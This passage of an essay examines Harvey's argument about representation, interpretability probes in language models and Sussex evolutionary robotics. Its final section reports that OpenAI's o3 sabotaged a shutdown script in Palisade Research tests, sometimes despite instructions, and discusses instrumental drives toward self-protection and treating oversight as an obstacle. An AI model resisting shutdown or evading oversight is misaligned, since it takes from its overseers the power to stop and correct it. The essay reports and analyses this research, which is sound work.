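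In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard offered a computational explanation of the backward fibres in the visual system. They proposed that these fibres carry predictions of what the lower area will receive, while the forward fibres carry the errors in those predictions. Whether or not the brain works this way, representations travel in both directions in their theory. Harvey's formula allows for that too, since two people in a conversation take turns being Q and S. The backward fibres are therefore a problem for one-way processing, which was usual at the time, but not for representation as such.

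### Users without an observer

Many philosophers have wanted a theory of representation that doesn't depend on an observer. The essay *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes the aim as being able to "read off from the natural facts" what a bunch of atoms is about. The philosopher Ruth Millikan published such a theory in 1984, eight years before Harvey's paper. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains that, in her theory, a sign stands between a producer and a consumer that evolved together, so that each can do its job in the normal way only if the other does too.

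David Papineau illustrates the idea with monkey calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016). One monkey produces a call, others consume it, and the consumers' behaviour fixes what it means. Suppose a call sends the hearers up into the trees, and this helped their ancestors survive only when a leopard was near. The call then represents a leopard, even if no scientist has ever heard it. It is false if a monkey gives it when there's no leopard.

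This theory meets Harvey's demand better than any other reply. The producer is Q, the consumer is S, and natural selection explains how the convention between them arose. The theory also weakens his argument from decomposition. If training shaped the weights of the OR node and the output node to work together, then the output node consumes what the OR node produces, even if an observer has drawn a box around both. The theory would even apply to the robot controllers that Harvey later evolved, since artificial selection gives their parts this kind of history.

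Millikan's theory works most easily where the producer and the consumer are separate animals. Selection acts on a whole animal or robot, and may not settle where inside it production stops and consumption starts. If every link in a trained network joins a producer to a consumer, representations are everywhere, and saying that a network contains some tells us very little. Harvey would still want to know which of them are worth mentioning.

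Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, asked instead which tasks could not be done without representations, and called these "representation-hungry". In one kind, an agent has to deal with something absent or merely possible, as when a person plans tomorrow's journey. In the other, it has to respond to a property that has no common physical form, as when a burglar picks out the valuable things in a room. A banknote and a violin share almost nothing that a sensor could detect. To do either kind of task, the argument goes, an agent must have some inner state that stands in for what its senses can't supply. Robots that steer by light or avoid walls don't refute this, because their tasks never required such a state.

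The argument doesn't say who Q and S are, but it does give a reason to expect that a search for them will succeed in some systems, which is useful if the question is experimental. Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that absence and abstraction can't settle the issue. They argue that whether thinking about absent things requires representations depends on whether simpler kinds of cognition do. An agent that deals with something out of sight must carry some trace of the past, but we can ask what makes that trace stand for something, just as we can with anything else.

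### Measuring what an evolved agent carries

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, made such traces the definition. For them, an agent represents its world to the extent that its internal states carry information about the world beyond what its sensors are currently receiving. In the notation of information theory, the measure is

I(world : internal states | sensors)

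and its unit is the bit. A camera scores zero, because the image reaching its sensor determines everything inside it. Now suppose an agent has lost sight of a falling block, and one of its nodes is on only if the block was moving right. The sensors are all off, so that node can add up to one bit about the block's direction.

They evolved simulated agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, which fell diagonally, one at a time, through a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent had four upward-facing sensors with a blind spot in the middle. Five of the eight possible sensor patterns were ambiguous, so an agent could succeed only by comparing what it sensed at different moments. Half the experiments used neural networks and half used "Markov brains", in which small logic gates link the nodes. Both had 16 nodes. The team ran each version 200 times for 10,000 generations and tested every agent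 on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction.

The average amount of representation rose in both kinds of network as the agents improved. In 18 of the 200 runs, Markov brains evolved to make no mistakes, while the best neural networks got 77 of the 80 cases right. At the end of the runs, Markov brains that represented more also tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the kind of network Harvey wrote about, the correlation was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that their neural networks formed memories less easily.

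The measure is an incomplete answer to Harvey. It covers P, the internal states, and R, but not Q or S. R comes from a list of four features that the researchers wrote themselves, such as whether the block is large and whether it is moving right, and they admit that the list reflects their own bias about what matters. The measure also counts the two motor nodes as internal, so part of an agent's score may reflect what it is already doing. A separate measurement comes closer to finding an S. As the Markov brains evolved, their motors came to depend less on the latest sensor readings, which suggests that the motors were using the internal states. The decomposition problem also remains, because most features turned out to be spread over several nodes. The researchers write that finding the combination that best represents a feature would require searching all the partitions of the network.

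### Looking inside language models

Much more evidence now comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models. One of its basic tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information in a form the probe can use. In Harvey's terms, the S that the probe identifies, meaning the one to whom the property is represented, is the researcher.

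A probe can also recover labels that the network doesn't represent. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to recover the labels from a language model's activations. A probe with one hidden layer got about 97% of parts of speech right, but also about 93% of the random labels. The probe had learned which word went with which label, since the model can't have been representing labels that Hewitt and Liang had made up.

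Researchers look for a user inside the model by changing the activations and seeing how the rest of the model responds. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2023) with a small network of the same design as a language model. They trained it to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, and gave it no information about the board. Their best probes read off the state of each square with an error rate of under 2%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 when the activations were left alone. The later layers were therefore using the same activity that the probe had read, so they can be named as S.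 Training had adjusted both the layers that produce the activity and the layers that use it, which accounts for the convention much as Millikan's theory would.

Li and colleagues labelled the discs black or white, and simple linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did badly, with errors of about 20%. In a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. This result bears on who chooses R, and it counts against the more relativist side of Harvey's argument. If a representation were only an observer's proposal, it would be hard to explain why one proposal did so much better than another.

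Harvey's claim that many decompositions are possible, with little reason to prefer one over another, is better supported. Maxime Méloux and colleagues in effect tested it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions, including exclusive-or, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Even for exclusive-or, they found dozens of sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a typical sub-network had hundreds of valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. The hand-built network above shows how this can happen. Its AND node is never on while its OR node is off, so an observer who only watches it run can describe the output node either as computing "OR but not AND" or as detecting whether the two hidden nodes differ. Both descriptions fit every case.

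Large models have a similar problem. Researchers often break up their activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation pattern from a few items in a long list of "features". They then try to label these features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. When two autoencoders had about 131,000 features each, only 30% of the features appeared in both.

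Interventions don't remove the ambiguity by themselves. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm and pass the usual intervention tests if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. They even got a perfect match between models with random weights and an algorithm for a language task that the models couldn't do. So an explanation of this kind is meaningful only if the researcher limits how complicated the matching can be, and that limit needs a justification.

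Harvey's S, the party to whom a symbol represents something, suggests a limit on how complex a probe can be. The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can use a linear pattern at once, but it may be unable to use a pattern that only an elaborate function could extract. This is a reason to take the linear probes on the Othello network more seriously than the complicated ones. But several layers together can compute an elaborate function, so how strict the limit should be depends on how much of the network one counts as S.

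## What did Harvey want to build instead, and did it work?

Harvey's own design for the Black Box starts from three axioms about an artificial brain. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, set them out in July 1992, and Harvey repeated them in November:

1. The brain is a physical system that fills a volume and has a finite number of input and output points on its surface.
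2. Events in the brain affect one another through physical signals, which cross the volume at finite speeds.
3. The same holds for any smaller volume inside the brain, down to a node that nobody can divide further.

One can get from the axioms to a network by imagining a closed surface around the whole brain and shrinking it. By the third axiom, signals cross the surface at a finite number of points, however small it becomes. When it encloses a single node, those points are the ends of the node's links. Signals travel at a finite speed, so every link has a timelag. The axioms allow a path to lead back to where it began, so the network can contain any number of loops.

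A clocked network built in hardware also satisfies the axioms, so they don't prove that individual timelags are useful. They also don't specify what a node does, and Harvey took the weighted sum and threshold from ordinary connectionism as the simplest choice.

The axioms exclude chemicals that diffuse through the brain, because a spreading chemical crosses a surface everywhere at once. Harvey acknowledged this omission. In 1998 Husbands and other Sussex colleagues added a simulated diffusing gas that altered how nearby nodes responded, and these networks evolved a solution to a visual task much faster than networks without the gas.

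### Why evolve a brain?

Harvey and his colleagues turned to artificial evolution mainly because they believed robot controllers would become too complex to design by hand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was then building robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors for one behaviour. Five layers can interact in 10 pairs and ten layers in 45, not counting interactions through the robot's surroundings. Evolution also suits networks with loops and unequal timelags, because researchers can score a robot's behaviour without understanding its network.

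Brooks had also proposed using evolution, but he wanted to evolve programs in a high-level language. Harvey and colleagues objected that the language's ready-made commands would bring in the designer's prejudices, and that small changes to a program would tend to have drastic effects. They wanted mutation to work on nodes and links, with noise throughout the network to make the effects of each change more gradual.

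Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, describe a typical round. They began with 60 random genotypes, strings of characters that specified a network and the positions of the robot's light sensors. A computer built each network, connected it to a simulated robot, and tested the robot eight times from different starting points. Only the lowest of the eight scores counted, so a lucky run did not help. The computer then ranked the genotypes and gave the best one an expected share of the next generation nearly eight times the average. Each child combined matching sections from two parents, with about one random change. The children and an unaltered copy of the best genotype then replaced the old population.

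Genotypes could grow in small steps that added nodes or links, a part of the method Harvey had worked out himself. He thought of evolution as a species adapting from where it already is, so he wanted a population of similar genotypes that gradually became more complex.

### Beer's networks and Watt's governor

The Sussex group came to favour a type of network that Randall Beer, of Case Western Reserve University, had used for simulated animals. It is the continuous-time recurrent network, and each of its nodes obeys the equation

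Tᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the state of node i, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The leak term −yᵢ makes the state decay towards zero when nothing else is acting on it. Tᵢ is the node's time constant. If it is 100 milliseconds, an undisturbed state falls to about 37% of its value in that time, and a node with a constant of 10 milliseconds decays ten times faster. The sum adds up the outputs of the other nodes, each multiplied by its weight wᵢⱼ. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps each output between 0 and 1, and the bias bⱼ shifts the point at which node j becomes active. Iᵢ is the input from the sensors.

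Harvey valued these networks partly because, with enough nodes, they can approximate any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. This guarantees that a suitable network exists, but evolution may not find it. Unlike the equation Harvey described in 1992, this one gives each node its own speed and puts no timelag on the links. Derrick, in a Durham University thesis on walking robots, went back to explicit delays and found complex behaviour even in small networks.

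Van Gelder's steam governor obeys an equation of the same general kind. If φ is the angle of its arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, then

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² sin φ cos φ − (g/l) sin φ − r dφ/dt

The first term is the outward push from the spinning, where n represents the gearing. The second is gravity (g) pulling down arms of length l, and the third is friction (r) at the hinges. Both equations describe a system with its own momentum or memory that is continuously coupled to something outside it.

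Eliasmith objected that van Gelder was replacing the metaphor of the mind as a computer with the metaphor of the mind as a governor. The objection is fair, since a resemblance to a governor is no better evidence about minds than a resemblance to a computer. It applies less to Harvey, who openly described his proposal as a change of metaphor and defended it by pointing to the machines it might lead people to build.

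### Two robots that learned nothing

In the 1993 experiment, the simulated robot had two driven wheels, six touch sensors and two light sensors. It started near the black wall of a round room with a white floor and ceiling, and its task was to reach the centre and stay there. At each of 100 time steps, it earned up to one point, depending on how close it was to the centre. Because it had to travel there first, the best possible total was about 75 to 85. The controllers were hard-wired, so a robot couldn't improve during its life.

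Cliff and colleagues ran eight populations for each scoring rule they tried. After 100 generations, three to five of the eight had typically improved only moderately, while the rest scored close to the maximum. The best robot drove to the centre and spun on the spot. Vision wasn't part of the scoring rule, but the robot had come to rely on it.

The following year the group moved to a real camera. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes a robot hung from a frame that could carry it around a small arena. A camera pointed down at a tilted mirror, which turned to face the robot's direction of travel. The network received input from four touch sensors and, from the camera, only the average brightness of three circular patches of the image. Evolution set the size and position of each patch. As far as the team knew, nobody had evolved visually guided behaviour in the real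 world before.

The population was 30, and each generation took about an hour and a half. The group started with large targets and moved on to smaller ones. They then put a white triangle and a white rectangle on the wall and rewarded robots for approaching the triangle and avoiding the rectangle. Successful controllers appeared after about 15 more generations. The solution needed only two of the patches, placed so that the triangle's sloping edge crossed them in a distinctive way as the robot turned. The robot could therefore tell the shapes apart by moving, without ever sensing a whole triangle.

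These experiments worked, but they tested only part of Harvey's proposal. Harvey and his colleagues evolved networks with loops but left out the individual timelags that he accused connectionists of ignoring. The genotype could have specified a separate weight and delay for every connection, yet in both experiments the group set all of them to one. Evolution could change only the light sensors or image patches, the number of hidden nodes, and which nodes were connected. In the simulation, all the nodes also updated together, although the number of updates between sensor readings varied at random.

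### A circuit without a clock

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, came closer to testing those. In 1995 he evolved a circuit that used sonar to guide a robot to the centre of a rectangular enclosure. *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines* (Cliff and Noble, 1997) describes the circuit as a network of logic gates with loops and no synchronised updating, so evolution could exploit the physical behaviour of the electronics.

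In 1996 Thompson tried a harder problem. On a 10-by-10 block of cells in a reconfigurable chip, he evolved a circuit to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The circuit had no clock or external timing components. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so a conventional designer would have used a clock. Using a population of 50 circuits, Thompson had a nearly perfect one after about 3,500 generations.

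Only about a third of the cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, presumably because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electrical coupling. The circuit also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. This is the best evidence from Sussex that evolution can use physical timing that designers normally suppress, but a circuit that works properly in only one part of one chip would be hard to sell.

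### What the evolved controllers contained

Cliff and colleagues analysed their best network much as a biologist studies an animal's nervous system. They removed connections that no longer did anything, recorded the activity of the rest while the robot moved, and traced what caused what. The touch sensors had become redundant once the robot could see the wall coming. One node that originally received signals from a touch sensor now processed visual signals. The team would have misunderstood what it did if they had relied on its original label.

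Cliff and Noble then asked whether controllers like these contain representations, but they had no definition of representation precise enough to settle the question by examining the mechanism. They concluded that representations posited by an outside observer may be illusory, or at best stand in for causes that nobody has identified yet. They said the usual theories of vision might be "internally consistent, computationally plausible, and entirely wrong" when applied to evolved machines or animals.

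That warning is reasonable, but the robots are weak evidence that vision in general can do without representations. Their targets were present throughout, so the robots didn't face the tasks that Clark and Toribio thought would require an inner stand-in. Cliff and Noble called their paper intentionally provocative and accepted that structured representations are useful in engineered systems such as medical imaging.

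### Why evolution did not take over robotics

In 1992 Harvey and colleagues expected evolution to replace hand design. Learning has since replaced much of the hand design in robotics, but most of that learning uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the result.

The main reason is that evolution takes so much computation. A hundred generations of 60 robots, with eight tests each, required 48,000 tests, which took a workstation about a day for a robot with two light sensors. Each test yields a single score, which doesn't show which of the network's connections contributed to it. Backpropagation calculates a useful change for every weight at once, and its advantage grows with the size of the network. Harvey had warned that evolution was "no short-cut recipe" and that more complex brains would need longer histories. According to Scientific American, life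 on Earth is the only system known to have kept producing new complexity indefinitely.

Simulation makes the tests easier to run, but a controller can evolve to depend on features that the real world lacks. To prevent this, the Sussex group based simulations on measurements from real robots and added noise at every level. Nick Jakobi showed that this could work when controllers he evolved in simulation guided a real robot towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Engineers who train robots by gradient-based learning now do much the same, randomising friction, weight and lighting in their simulations. Evolving controllers on real hardware also caused problems. Controllers that Harvey and colleagues evolved by day failed at night under artificial light, and those evolved at night failed by day, because no evaluation lasted long enough to include the change.

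The designer's assumptions could also enter an evolved robot through the rule used to score it. Harvey gives the example of a robot that should cross a crowded floor without hitting anything. If the score is the distance travelled, the winners are robots that whirl around in tight circles, and the experimenter has to rewrite the rule to reward fairly straight movement. *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey by Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), promises "minimal (or controllable) prejudices", which is more defensible than claiming to have none. Gradient-based learning has the same problem whenever it trains a robot on a score.

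The tasks did become more interesting. By 2005 researchers had evolved robots that relearned which landmark pointed to a goal, robots that recovered after their vision was inverted, and teams of identical robots that divided up roles. But the survey presents the method mainly as a scientific tool for studying minimal models of cognition. A small robot is an advantage for that purpose, although Harvey admitted that the evolved networks were often too opaque to understand.

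Evolved controllers are now much less common than gradient-trained ones. In 2023 a drone called Swift, whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, beat champion human pilots in races. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, adapts a large pretrained model to control robot arms that can fold paper. Evolution remains useful where gradients are hard to get. In a 2023 system called Eureka, a language model wrote and repeatedly revised scoring rules for simulated robots, a selection step kept the best rules, and gradient-based learning trained the controllers. At Sussex, people had written the scoring rules and evolution had built the controllers. Eureka also mutates high-level programs, which Harvey had advised against, though a language model makes far more sensible changes than random mutation.

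### The argument with Hinton

Harvey's preference for learning from scores predated his robots. Hinton recalled in the University of Sussex's obituary that Harvey already preferred reinforcement learning to backpropagation when he returned to AI in 1986, and that the two friends argued over it for the next four decades. Reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour according to how well it turns out, without anyone supplying the correct action. Evolution also works from a score, but the score covers a whole life and the changes come in the next generation.

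Neither man clearly won. Swift learned from scores, as Harvey would have wished, but it used backpropagation to work out how to change its weights. Developers of language models also combine scores with backpropagation. Hinton moved towards a view that Thompson's circuit illustrates when he proposed "mortal computation" in 2022, in which what a machine has learned works only on its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* cites that proposal alongside Harvey's last major paper on AI, which also has mortality in its title.

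### Could a tool be dangerous?

In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024), Harvey argues that existing AI systems can't want to take over because they are tools, and tools have no motivations. If AI harms humanity, he argues, the blame may lie exclusively with its human users, because "the robots could not care less".

Harvey's 2005 chapter gives reasons for the premise. It reserves words such as "goal" and "desire" mainly for living creatures, whose primary goal is survival and whose other goals derive from it. Evolution produced creatures with wants because organisms that sought food and avoided harm left more offspring. A language model has no comparable ancestry and doesn't have to keep itself alive.

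Hinton came to the opposite conclusion about the danger. Heffernan, a critic of such warnings, lists him in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) among the signatories of a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The best reply to Harvey is an argument Steve Omohundro made in 2008, which doesn't require machines to care about anything. He argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He called these tendencies "drives". *Moral zombies* objects that the word is misleading, since a machine feels no pull towards anything. But *Instrumental succession* points out that Omohundro meant a disposition, with no psychology implied, and that Nick Bostrom restated the argument in terms of instrumental values. Watt's governor also counteracts changes in an engine's speed without wanting anything.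 Similarly, an AI system that is good at finding ways to finish a task may find that preventing its own shutdown is one of them.

On this view, people should worry about a machine precisely because it couldn't care less. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and causes extinction through "indifference to human survival". There is some experimental evidence that models can treat oversight as an obstacle. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and warned them that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, occasionally even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and a clear instruction greatly reduced the behaviour, but it didn't require a lifelike fear of death. Harvey could still blame the people who trained and deployed the model,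 but they would have to prevent the behaviour either way.

If motives come from a history of selection for survival, as Harvey argues, then his own programme of evolving robots to keep themselves in working order is a way of giving machines motives. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini considers this kind of lifelike agency a more plausible threat than superintelligence. In *The Odyssey of the Fittest* (2025), simulated agents that put survival first abandoned ethical choices as their surroundings became more dangerous.

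Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition could select for selfish AI systems even if nobody sets out to evolve them. *The Selfish Machine* replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, so AI systems need not develop animal-like drives. The Sussex robots were an intermediate case, rather like livestock, because their mutations were random but people decided which robots would breed.
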